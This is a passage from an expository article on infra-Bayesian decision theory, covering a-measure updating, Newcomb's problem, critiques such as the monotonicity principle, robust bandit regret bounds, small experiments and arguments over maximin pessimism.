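Appel and Kosoy's solution keeps a record of the compensation. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use for finite problems, an affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a scaled probability measure λμ and an offset b, where neither λ nor b is negative. It assigns a payoff f the value

a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is, for our purposes here, a set of a-measures, and the value the agent assigns to f is the lowest a(f) over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. Diffractor and Vanessa also allow measures with negative parts, but use them only in intermediate steps of the mathematics.

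Let L be the observed event and g the payoff that the agent would have received had L not occurred. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ · E_μ[g outside L]).

Here E_μ[g outside L] is the sum of g over the outcomes outside L, each weighted by its probability. The update removes those outcomes from the measure but keeps their contribution to the expected payoff as part of the offset.

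Following the two extreme values of q is enough for the urn, because the update is linear and cannot create new extremes. The payoff g is 1 on yellow because either bet would have won.

| | From q = 0 | From q = 2/3 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Weight on blue | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Offset | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Value of the bet now on red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
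| Value of the bet now on blue | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still prefers blue, and the values are the same as before the news. This is true in general, because the update only rearranges the agent's original calculation.

A final step rescales the infradistribution so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. It subtracts the lowest value of the payoff 0 from every value, then divides by the difference between the lowest values of the payoffs 1 and 0. In the urn example these lowest values are already 0 and 1, so nothing changes. If every credal set has one member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

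When the agent has several hypotheses, it also multiplies the weight of each one by its divisor, just as an ordinary Bayesian multiplies by the probability of the observation. The divisor is the highest probability that the credal set allows for L if g is 1 everywhere outside L, and the lowest if g is 0 there. For "not yellow", these probabilities are 1 and 1/3.

### Beliefs that depend on what did not happen

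An agent that updates this way has to remember what it would have received on branches that can no longer occur. In the urn, the offset makes the agent act as if the probability were exactly 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue. If the bets had instead been on red alone and blue alone, yellow would have paid 0, and after the same news and rescaling the agent would act as if the marble were certainly red. The updated belief therefore depends on the agent's payoffs as well as its evidence.

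Gilboa and Schmeidler studied rules of this kind in their 1993 paper *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. Under these rules, an agent that has received some news evaluates a choice as part of a larger act, with a fixed result for the case where the news was different. If that result is the best possible one, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. This happens in the first version of the urn, where only q = 2/3 matters after the update.

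Diffractor and Vanessa show how the rule works for an agent whose actions matter on both branches. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it receives 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the other, it receives 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to them.

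Suppose the coin shows heads, and the agent would have said "tails" on tails. The tails branch would have contributed 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75, with a worst case of 0.5, so the agent should say "tails". If it looked only at the heads branch, both answers would seem equally good, because either might yield 0.

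If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the contributions are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now gives 0.5 and 0.25, and saying "tails" gives 0 and 0.75, so "heads" is better. The right answer on heads depends on what the agent would have said on tails.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid the reversal by requiring the credal set to be rectangular, which means that any probabilities the set allows for the news can be combined with any conditional probabilities it allows afterwards. Updating each distribution by Bayes' rule is then consistent with the original plan, and the agent does not need to remember other branches.

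The urn's credal set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the probability of red given "not yellow", but each value of one goes with only one value of the other. If we add the missing combinations, red can have any probability from 1/9 to 1. In the worst case, "blue or yellow" is then worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The agent prefers "red or yellow" before the news and red after it, so the reversal disappears. But the agent has given up its knowledge that a third of the marbles are red, and it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice.

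### Newcomb's problem

So far, the environment has responded only to the history. Some environments respond to the agent's policy, because another agent predicts it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average and agents that take both receive $11,000. But the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. An agent that follows causal decision theory accepts the second argument and takes both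 boxes.

An ordinary maximin agent also takes both boxes if it treats "full" and "empty" as two possible environments, because taking one box might yield nothing, while taking both yields at least $1,000. This credal set leaves out the connection between the agent's policy and the prediction, which Diffractor and Vanessa restore with the "Nirvana trick". Each environment contains a fixed prediction, and the agent receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana, if it ever acts against that prediction.

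| Policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An incorrect prediction would give the agent an infinite reward, so Murphy always chooses the environment with the correct prediction. The agent therefore takes one box.

The trick with infinite reward requires deterministic policies. An agent that took both boxes with 1% probability would have some positive probability of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so Murphy could not make it finite by choosing between them. Diffractor and Vanessa accept the restriction partly because a random policy requires a source of randomness that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. They also mention a version in which Nirvana gives the highest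 ordinary reward forever, which fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems.

Another limit appears in a variant of the problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Murphy can choose the environment where the prediction is "both boxes" and the second box is empty. An agent that would have taken only the full box never sees it full, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that would have taken both. If the predictor makes the wrong choice about filling the box 1% of the time, the false prediction sometimes leads to a full box and therefore to Nirvana, so Murphy has to choose the correct prediction. Taking only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty is then worth $990,010, compared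 with $11,000 for always taking both.

One can also build the dependence into the hypothesis directly. Diffractor and Vanessa use a "belief function", which assigns to each policy a set of possible distributions over histories. In the original problem, it assigns a full box to the policy of taking one box and an empty box to the policy of taking both. The Nirvana trick translates such functions into sets of ordinary environments. In either form, the hypothesis already includes the predictor's reliability, so the agent does not work it out for itself.

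### Policies that fail outside their hypotheses

Incomplete hypotheses are meant to let an agent do well in a world it cannot fully describe. Matolcsi, who also wrote *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, considers the approach promising but calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak". He objects that a policy can do nearly as well as possible under every hypothesis in a class but fail badly elsewhere.

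The following numbers illustrate his argument. The loss from action B is always 1 more than the loss from action A, and seeing a 1 adds a loss of 3 whatever the agent does. Each hypothesis restricts only the probability of a 1 at a single step. One policy plays B as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and plays A forever after the first exception.

If a hypothesis prevents Murphy from choosing either bit with certainty, the alternation soon breaks and the policy loses little. If Murphy can choose both bits with certainty and alternates them, the agent loses 2.5 per step: 1.5 from the observations and 1 from playing B. But Murphy can do more harm by always choosing 1, in which case the agent loses 3 per step. The policy is therefore nearly optimal under every hypothesis. In a world where the bits always alternate, however, it chooses the worse action forever.

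Richer hypotheses remove this particular failure, and incomplete ones have an advantage here. Suppose a bit sequence has 1s exactly at the positions not divisible by any square number above 1, about 61% of all positions. No hypothesis with finitely many hidden states predicts this sequence exactly. An incomplete hypothesis can still specify that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and leave the others open.

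Under this hypothesis, Murphy can place 1s on two thirds of the positions, so an agent that always plays A loses an average of 2 per step. A policy that plays B whenever it sees the square-free pattern would lose more, about 3 · 0.608 + 1 ≈ 2.82 per step, if Murphy produced that pattern. An agent that does well under the hypothesis therefore cannot have this flaw. Matolcsi sees this as the main hope of the theory, but nobody has shown which collection of simple hypotheses would approximate every world the agent is likely to encounter.

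He also describes agents of both kinds that fall for false promises. The observations spell out in Morse code that a reward will follow if the agent keeps taking the worse action. If the prior favours hypotheses in which the message is true over other explanations of the code, the agent complies, receives nothing, and then complies with the next message. A simplicity prior might prevent this, but it might also protect an ordinary Bayesian.

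### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

In another of Matolcsi's examples, an agent has learned only that a hot stove burns. One day several good things happen that its hypotheses do not guarantee, such as finding a coin. Matolcsi suggests that the agent may then have no reason to stay away from the stove.

The reason is that maximin compares plans only by their worst cases. Suppose the coin is worth 5 and a burn is worth −3. If the coin appears, a plan to touch the stove only after finding it yields 2, and a plan never to touch the stove yields 5. Both yield 0 if the coin doesn't appear. If the hypothesis allows the coin never to appear, both plans have a worst case of 0, so maximin permits the agent to burn itself. Correspondingly, the belief cannot be rescaled after the coin appears, because the hypothesis's divisor in the update is 0.

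Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. If the agent also has a hypothesis that guarantees a coin with a probability of at least 0.1, touching the stove lowers the worst case under that hypothesis by 0.3, so the agent doesn't touch it. The agent therefore needs hypotheses that account for most of its good fortune.

One suggestion is to add hypotheses on which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because one must specify an averaging period. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually violate any limit for a fixed period. A limit over the agent's whole life would have to refer to its discount rate. Learning is usually defined for agents that become more patient while the hypotheses stay the same, which rules out hypotheses that refer to the discount rate.

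### The monotonicity principle

The most uncomfortable objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published in 2021. Its hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs, and the agent's utility depends on those computations instead of on its percepts. Running a computation twice gives the same utility as running it once.

The theory implies a monotonicity principle, under which the agent acts as if no event had negative value. Matolcsi illustrates it with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. Because the agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, it assumes that vast numbers of identical tortures already take place elsewhere, so one more would add almost nothing to the harm. It does not assume the same about the ice cream, since ice cream elsewhere would be good, and it therefore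 accepts the bargain.

Matolcsi argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism to any infra-Bayesian agent for which the badness of identical copies grows more slowly than their number. If it grows with the square root, for example, adding one copy to a trillion adds only about 0.0000005 times the badness of a single copy. If every copy counted equally, it would add the full badness of a single copy, and the problem would disappear. But physicalism depends on the assumption that copies do not count separately, and Matolcsi finds a weaker version of that assumption plausible.

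Kosoy replies that the principle follows only if, as far as the agent knows, anything could be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this because hypotheses then have convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning but says nobody knows whether they are necessary. She also mentions other ways to explain or avoid the principle, and says she is proposing research directions and does not want anyone to build a powerful AI on these assumptions now. She has nevertheless called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and says every solution she knows requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. LessWrong lists a later attempt by Marcus Ogren, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025.

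## What can be learned when the rest is adversarial: regret bounds and experiments

Matolcsi's complaint about weak guarantees concerns infra-Bayesian agents in general. When an agent faces the same kind of choice many times, stronger theorems bound how much reward it loses while learning which incomplete hypothesis is true.

The simplest such problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses an "arm" (an action) and receives a reward. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed but unknown reward distribution. The learner's regret is T times the expected reward of the best arm, minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round tends to zero.

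### Robust bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaced the fixed distribution of each arm with a credal set. She and her co-authors now call these problems robust bandits. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x, and the learner knows a class H of possible hypotheses. Before the first round, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from H without revealing it. Each round then has four steps:

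1. The learner chooses an arm x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from this distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

The adversary can choose differently in every round and can respond to everything the learner has done. Kosoy uses it mainly to represent the parts of the world that are too complicated to model.

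The guaranteed value of an arm under h is its lower expectation,

v_h(x) = min_{P ∈ h(x)} E_P[r(x, y)].

Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret is

R_T = T · V* − E[r(x_1, y_1) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

This compares the learner with a player who knows h* but not what the adversary will do, and who therefore uses maximin.

Suppose under h*, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Then V* is 0.4. If the adversary always uses 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, a learner that always picks arm 2 has zero regret, even though arm 1 would have given 0.3 more reward per round. If the adversary uses 0.8 for arm 2, the same learner has a regret of −0.4 per round.

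A stricter benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight. Against any adversary, the standard algorithm Exp3 has regret of about √(kT) relative to this benchmark, where k is the number of arms. This bound is useless with infinitely many arms, and other algorithms work only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, for example linearly. In a robust bandit, only the credal sets have to depend on the arm regularly, so the adversary can still make the reward jump between two almost identical arms.

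The learner's class H must contain a hypothesis that the environment never violates, but it does not have to contain the true environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but for the people around it, one can specify only a set of distributions. The requirement on H is still a form of realizability, because the theorems no longer apply if every hypothesis in H is false.

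An environment may satisfy several hypotheses at once. The regret bound then holds for each of them, so the learner's average reward must approach the highest value that any of them guarantees. If arm 1's probability of giving a reward is in fact always at least 0.6, and H contains this hypothesis, the learner must earn about 0.6 per round, not just 0.4.

### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism within them

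Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value among those that fit the observations, then plays the arm that achieves this value. Sunehag and Hutter's agents use the same kind of optimism, but their hypotheses are complete environments.

Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under the first, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6, and arm B does so with probability at least 0.2. Under the second, the two numbers are swapped. The learner starts with A, but the second hypothesis is true. If the adversary still lets A give an average reward of 0.6, the learner loses nothing by its mistake. If the average is clearly lower, the learner can reject the first hypothesis and switch to B. The adversary therefore can't do much harm without revealing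 which hypothesis is true.

It can do a little harm, because random variation makes small shortfalls hard to detect. Over 10,000 rounds with a winning probability of 0.6, the standard deviation of the number of wins is about 49, so a total shortfall of 49 would look like bad luck. Both this variation and the regret in Kosoy's main theorem grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors in the regret. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

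The theorem covers linear hypotheses. Outcomes are vectors, and each hypothesis restricts only the outcome's mean. The allowed means are the possible outcomes that satisfy certain linear equations, so they form a flat slice through the outcome space.

Kosoy illustrates this with a city that has three roads. Two lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and the third crosses both. Every day, the learner sets the durations of the traffic lights at the two crossings and then observes the number of trips on each road. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights. If a light is red for 60 seconds and green for 40, a driver meets red with probability 0.6 and then waits 30 seconds on average, so the average wait per driver is 18 seconds.

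The hypotheses specify the mean number of trips on the third road and the mean total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. They don't specify how the leisure trips divide between the two destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films, or the lights themselves. In the worst case, all leisure drivers take whichever of their two roads has the longer average wait. The setting with the best guarantee therefore makes the two waits equal. If one were shorter, the learner could lengthen it to help drivers on the third road without affecting the worst case for leisure trips.

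The credal set is the same for every arm in the traffic example, but in a more abstract example it rotates with the arm. There are three outcomes, whose possible probabilities form a triangle, and only the third gives a reward of 1. The learner chooses an angle as its arm, and an unknown constant is added to that angle. The credal set is the line through the centre of the triangle at the resulting angle. If the line is parallel to the side opposite the third outcome, the probability of that outcome is 1/3 everywhere on the line. At any other angle, the adversary can move along the line to a point where that probability is lower. The learner therefore needs to find the constant, or at least avoid angles that let the adversary do this.

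Requiring flatness excludes some simple hypotheses. If the only outcome is a reward between 0 and 1, a flat slice is either a single number or the whole interval, which rules out the hypothesis that the mean reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Kosoy assumes flatness because it makes an upper bound much easier to prove, and she notes that there are strong negative results for some simple bandits without it.

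The bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class and on two geometric quantities, S and R. S measures how far the slices are from just touching the edge of the outcome space. If a line just touches a circle of radius 1, moving it inwards by 0.01 turns the point of contact into a segment of length 0.28, so a tiny error about the hypothesis greatly changes what the adversary may do. The same shift hardly affects a line through the centre. Lower bounds for special cases show that a general bound has to depend on all three quantities.

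If the best arm's guarantee exceeds those of the alternatives by a fixed gap, suitably defined, Kosoy obtains regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, much more slowly than √T. This result applies to some repeated zero-sum games, which are a special case of robust bandits.

### Decisions with several steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks in which the agent makes several decisions in a row. An "arm" can be a complete policy for one episode, and the outcome can be everything that happens in that episode. The learner then plays T episodes.

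Their main example is a robust Markov decision process. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state and action has a credal set for the next state instead of a single distribution. With S states (not the geometric quantity above), A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order

H · √(S³ · A · T),

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the new bound depends more strongly on the number of states.

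The benchmark matters in this setting because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length, as an earlier impossibility result for robust decision processes shows. Regret against the worst-case value avoids this growth.

The proof measures how much reward the learner has to give up to obtain information. In each round, an estimator produces a model M̄ of the environment, and the learner chooses its actions at random from a distribution p. One version of the resulting quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, is

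min_p max_M ( V_M − E_{a∼p}[v_M̄(a)] − γ · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ).

Here V_M is the highest guaranteed value under a hypothesis M, and v_M̄(a) is the guaranteed value of the action a under the estimate. The last term credits actions that would expose a difference between M and the estimate, and γ sets how information is weighed against reward. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find actions that either earn nearly as much as M guarantees or help to test M.

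For ordinary hypotheses, D is a symmetric distance between probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy extend it to a one-sided distance between sets of distributions. D(Ψ → Φ) takes each distribution in Ψ, finds the distance to the nearest distribution in Φ, and returns the largest of these distances. If Ψ contains only a fair coin and Φ contains coins of every bias, D(Ψ → Φ) is 0, because data from a fair coin never contradict the hypothesis that any coin is possible. D(Φ → Ψ) is positive, because Φ contains biased coins and Ψ does not.

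Estimation is also harder than in the ordinary case. An estimator that averages past outcomes may overestimate the reward so much that the total error grows in proportion to T, so Appel and Kosoy instead use an estimator that imitates a prediction market, much as Kosoy had used gamblers to build her forecaster.

The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to some power below 1. For linear robust bandits, the dependence of the regret bound on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class also falls from Z² to Z. The theory does not cover how to compute the decisions efficiently, and it is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in robust decision processes.

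### A case that a computer can handle

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits that allows both low regret and fast computation. The arms x and the outcomes y are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of equations of the form

Cy + Bx + d = 0

for the mean outcome y, where the learner does not know the matrices B and C or the vector d.

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm. They combine each arm and mean outcome into a vector (1, x, y). The vectors that satisfy the equations lie in an unknown flat subspace. If the learner could observe mean outcomes exactly, each observation outside the part it already knew would reveal a new direction of this subspace. Because single outcomes are noisy, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions it has observed and thin in the others. It starts with a small ball of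 radius 1/√n and plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more.
2. Otherwise, it finds the lowest reward within the ellipsoid for each arm, and plays the arm for which this is highest.
3. After n rounds, it averages the outcomes. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include the vector.

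The ellipsoid mostly contains outcomes that resemble what the adversary has already done. Worse outcomes may still be possible, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. The learner never needs to learn about directions the adversary does not use.

The average of n outcomes typically differs from the true mean by about 1/√n. Blocks that don't enlarge the ellipsoid therefore add at most about 1/√n of regret per round, or T/√n over the whole game. A block that does enlarge it may add up to n, but each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least 41%, so there are only about log n of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and both terms are 10,000.

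The final algorithm reduces the regret to √T by ending a block as soon as the outcomes have moved far enough from the ellipsoid. It also considers every possible outcome, penalizing those outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them. Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same lower bound.

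Finding the best arm means solving a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem inside it. Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner problem into a maximisation as well, which leaves a single quadratic problem with at most nine constraints, however many dimensions there are. A theorem by Daniel Bienstock gives a polynomial-time method for solving such problems to any desired precision.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

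Slightly more general versions of this bandit are NP-hard. A polynomial-time learner for them, with regret that grows as a power of T below 1, would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Three changes have this effect:

- The outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
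- The matrix C, which multiplies the outcome, depends on the arm.

The first change matters most for general agents. The probabilities of finitely many outcomes form a simplex, and AIXI normally has a finite set of percepts. The second change is harmless if the arms form a simplex, because the learner can run Exp3 on the corners alone. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, which is too many for this approach.

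In these three cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Learning must then be hard too, because one could use a fast learner to find that arm. One would simulate the learner, always give it the worst outcome that the hypothesis allows, and pick at random one of the arms it chose. If the learner had low regret, this arm would probably be nearly optimal.

Kosoy and Pathak also construct a bandit in which planning is easy and only learning is hard. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of k points, which is also the best arm under that hypothesis. The adversary shows the learner the same network in every round, and the reward is the fraction of pairs in the chosen set that the network connects. If the network contains a set of k points all connected to one another, the observations fit the hypothesis for that set, and that hypothesis guarantees a reward of 1. To achieve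 low regret, the learner then has to find such a set, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

### Experiments with a small infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for problems in which the state never changes. The agent represents its belief as a finite list of a-measures, the scaled probability measures with offsets described earlier. As a check, they gave the agent a single a-measure and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits. Its choices and regret were identical to those of a Bayesian agent.

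The first test of worst-case reasoning uses the two intervals from the example above. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability in [0.3, 0.7] and arm 2 with probability in [0.4, 0.8], and both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the allowed region. An agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always chooses arm 1. This agent can lose up to 0.5 per step relative to the better arm in the actual environment, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3.

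The result depends on the choice of these priors. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the allowed region would also choose arm 2. So would maximax, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret, because both ends of arm 2's interval are higher. The experiment therefore shows the danger of an arbitrary confident prior, but it gives no reason to prefer maximin to the other rules. It doesn't demonstrate learning either, because the agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary could be using those rewards to lure the agent.

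The second experiment is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy both above and below this threshold. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach works in other games with predictors, some of which require random choices.

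### The trap bandit

The third experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens, while in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000.

All agents start with the same prior over which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and assumes the worse case. The greedy Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and another Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling. The table shows regret relative to the best policy for the actual world.

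| Probability of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
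| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe and the Bayesian prior is right, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The infra-Bayesian agent makes these choices because it keeps treating the better arm as a possible trap.

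The results are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull would then have an expected loss of 9.6, exactly the median regret of the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky setting. The probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls would be about 63%, close to the catastrophe rates of the misspecified agents.

With these numbers, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid it as soon as it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. So the infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only when the Bayesian agent's prior gives the risky world too little probability. A Bayesian agent that put the risk at 10% would also begin cautiously, even though the true figure was 99%. A designer who anticipates the disaster can therefore get much of the same protection by giving it a modest probability in the prior.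 The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent must also anticipate the disaster, because the agent's hypotheses have to include the risky worlds.

Under the robust-bandit benchmark, an agent that always takes the worse arm in the mostly safe setting would have no regret, because the best guaranteed reward is 0.3 per step when both safe and risky worlds are possible. The agent has regret of 39.6 only when compared with an agent that knows the world is safe.

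Aryal and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Their agent handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and they say its regret still grows linearly with time.

### The distance to AIXI

In a robust bandit, the learner's actions cannot change what the arms guarantee in later rounds, because the credal sets stay the same even if the adversary remembers the past. In an episodic decision process, a bad choice can ruin the current episode but not the next one. AIXI has a single history without resets, so one mistake may reduce all its later rewards. One could treat AIXI's whole existence as one episode and its policies as the arms, but then T, the number of episodes, would be 1, and a bound that permits losses during the early episodes would guarantee nothing.

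The hypothesis classes are also much smaller than AIXI's, which is infinite and has no limit on the number of dimensions or states. In the worked-out cases that number is finite, and the regret bounds grow with it. Appel and Kosoy's general framework permits other classes, but it gives a useful bound only if the decision-estimation coefficient is small and a good estimator exists.

No one seems to have proved a regret bound for a universal class of incomplete hypotheses yet. Such a bound would be impossible if the class contained every computable environment as a single-member hypothesis, because some environments have traps, where the agent can't undo a wrong first step. A theorem for AIXI-like agents would have to exclude traps or compare the agent with a weaker benchmark.

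## Arguments for and against assuming the worst

Regret bounds measure how close a learner comes to the worst-case benchmark, but they don't justify using that benchmark. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't justify it either, because one of them, uncertainty aversion, already assumes pessimism. Other arguments for assuming the worst are based on guarantees, computability, the limits of optimisation, and the short programs in AIXI's mixture.

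### Promising only what a hypothesis guarantees

Kosoy's argument concerns what one can prove about an agent. It has three premises:

1. Some features of the world are too complex for the agent to have justified probabilities for them.
2. If a hypothesis leaves such features open, the most one can promise about a policy under that hypothesis is its lower expectation.
3. An agent should choose the policy with the best promise.

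Kosoy defends the claim about complexity in an interview with AXRP (2021). A Bayesian agent can only work with hypotheses of limited complexity, so the agent is certain that the world is no more complex than that. She calls this belief dogmatic and false. Averaging over a credal set doesn't help, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about everything. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the world has some simple properties.

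The claim about promises follows from the definition of lower expectation. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, C guarantees 4. An optimist using maximax chooses B, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 3.2. In a repeated zero-sum game, as Kosoy notes, the guaranteed value is the value of the game, and a competent opponent can prevent the agent from getting more.

The pessimism comes from the third premise, which a critic can reject because an action's guaranteed payoff is not the same as its expected payoff. C guarantees 4, but if the probability of the first state is 0.2, B has an expected payoff of 6.4. The trap bandit example showed that such caution can lose a lot of reward when most worlds are safe.

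Maximin can also lead to reckless choices. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the rule, describes two boxes with two drawers each. The agent has to choose a drawer without knowing which box it faces.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 | Gain $10 |

Drawer A has an expected payoff of $3 in Box 1 and $5 in Box 2, so its lower expectation is $3, compared with $2 for B. A maximin agent that has no probabilities for the boxes and cares only about expected money therefore chooses A, even though A loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and B can't lose anything. The essay concludes that maximin is cautious about one kind of uncertainty but takes risks with the rest. An agent that gave Box 2 a probability above 1/6 would choose B.

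A defender of the worst-expectation rule can reply that a rule based on the worst outcome would sacrifice almost everything to avoid one unlikely accident. But a guarantee about an expectation is only useful if the agent plays often enough for its results to average out. Even after 10,000 plays of drawer A in Box 1, the average payoff would typically differ from $3 by about $100.

Kosoy has also described an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee a designer might want can be written as a worst case over some set of environments. For example, minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. The designer still has to decide which guarantee the agent should pursue.

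Infra-Bayesian agents also do well in Newcomb's problem, but an optimist can do equally well. Under the Nirvana trick, a wrong prediction earns an infinite reward, so a pessimist disregards that possibility. If a wrong prediction instead earns an infinite negative reward, the best case always contains a correct prediction, so an optimist using maximax also takes one box. Hurwicz's rule fails with either version if it gives some weight to both the best and the worst case, because every policy's value is then infinite.

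### Disaster behind every choice

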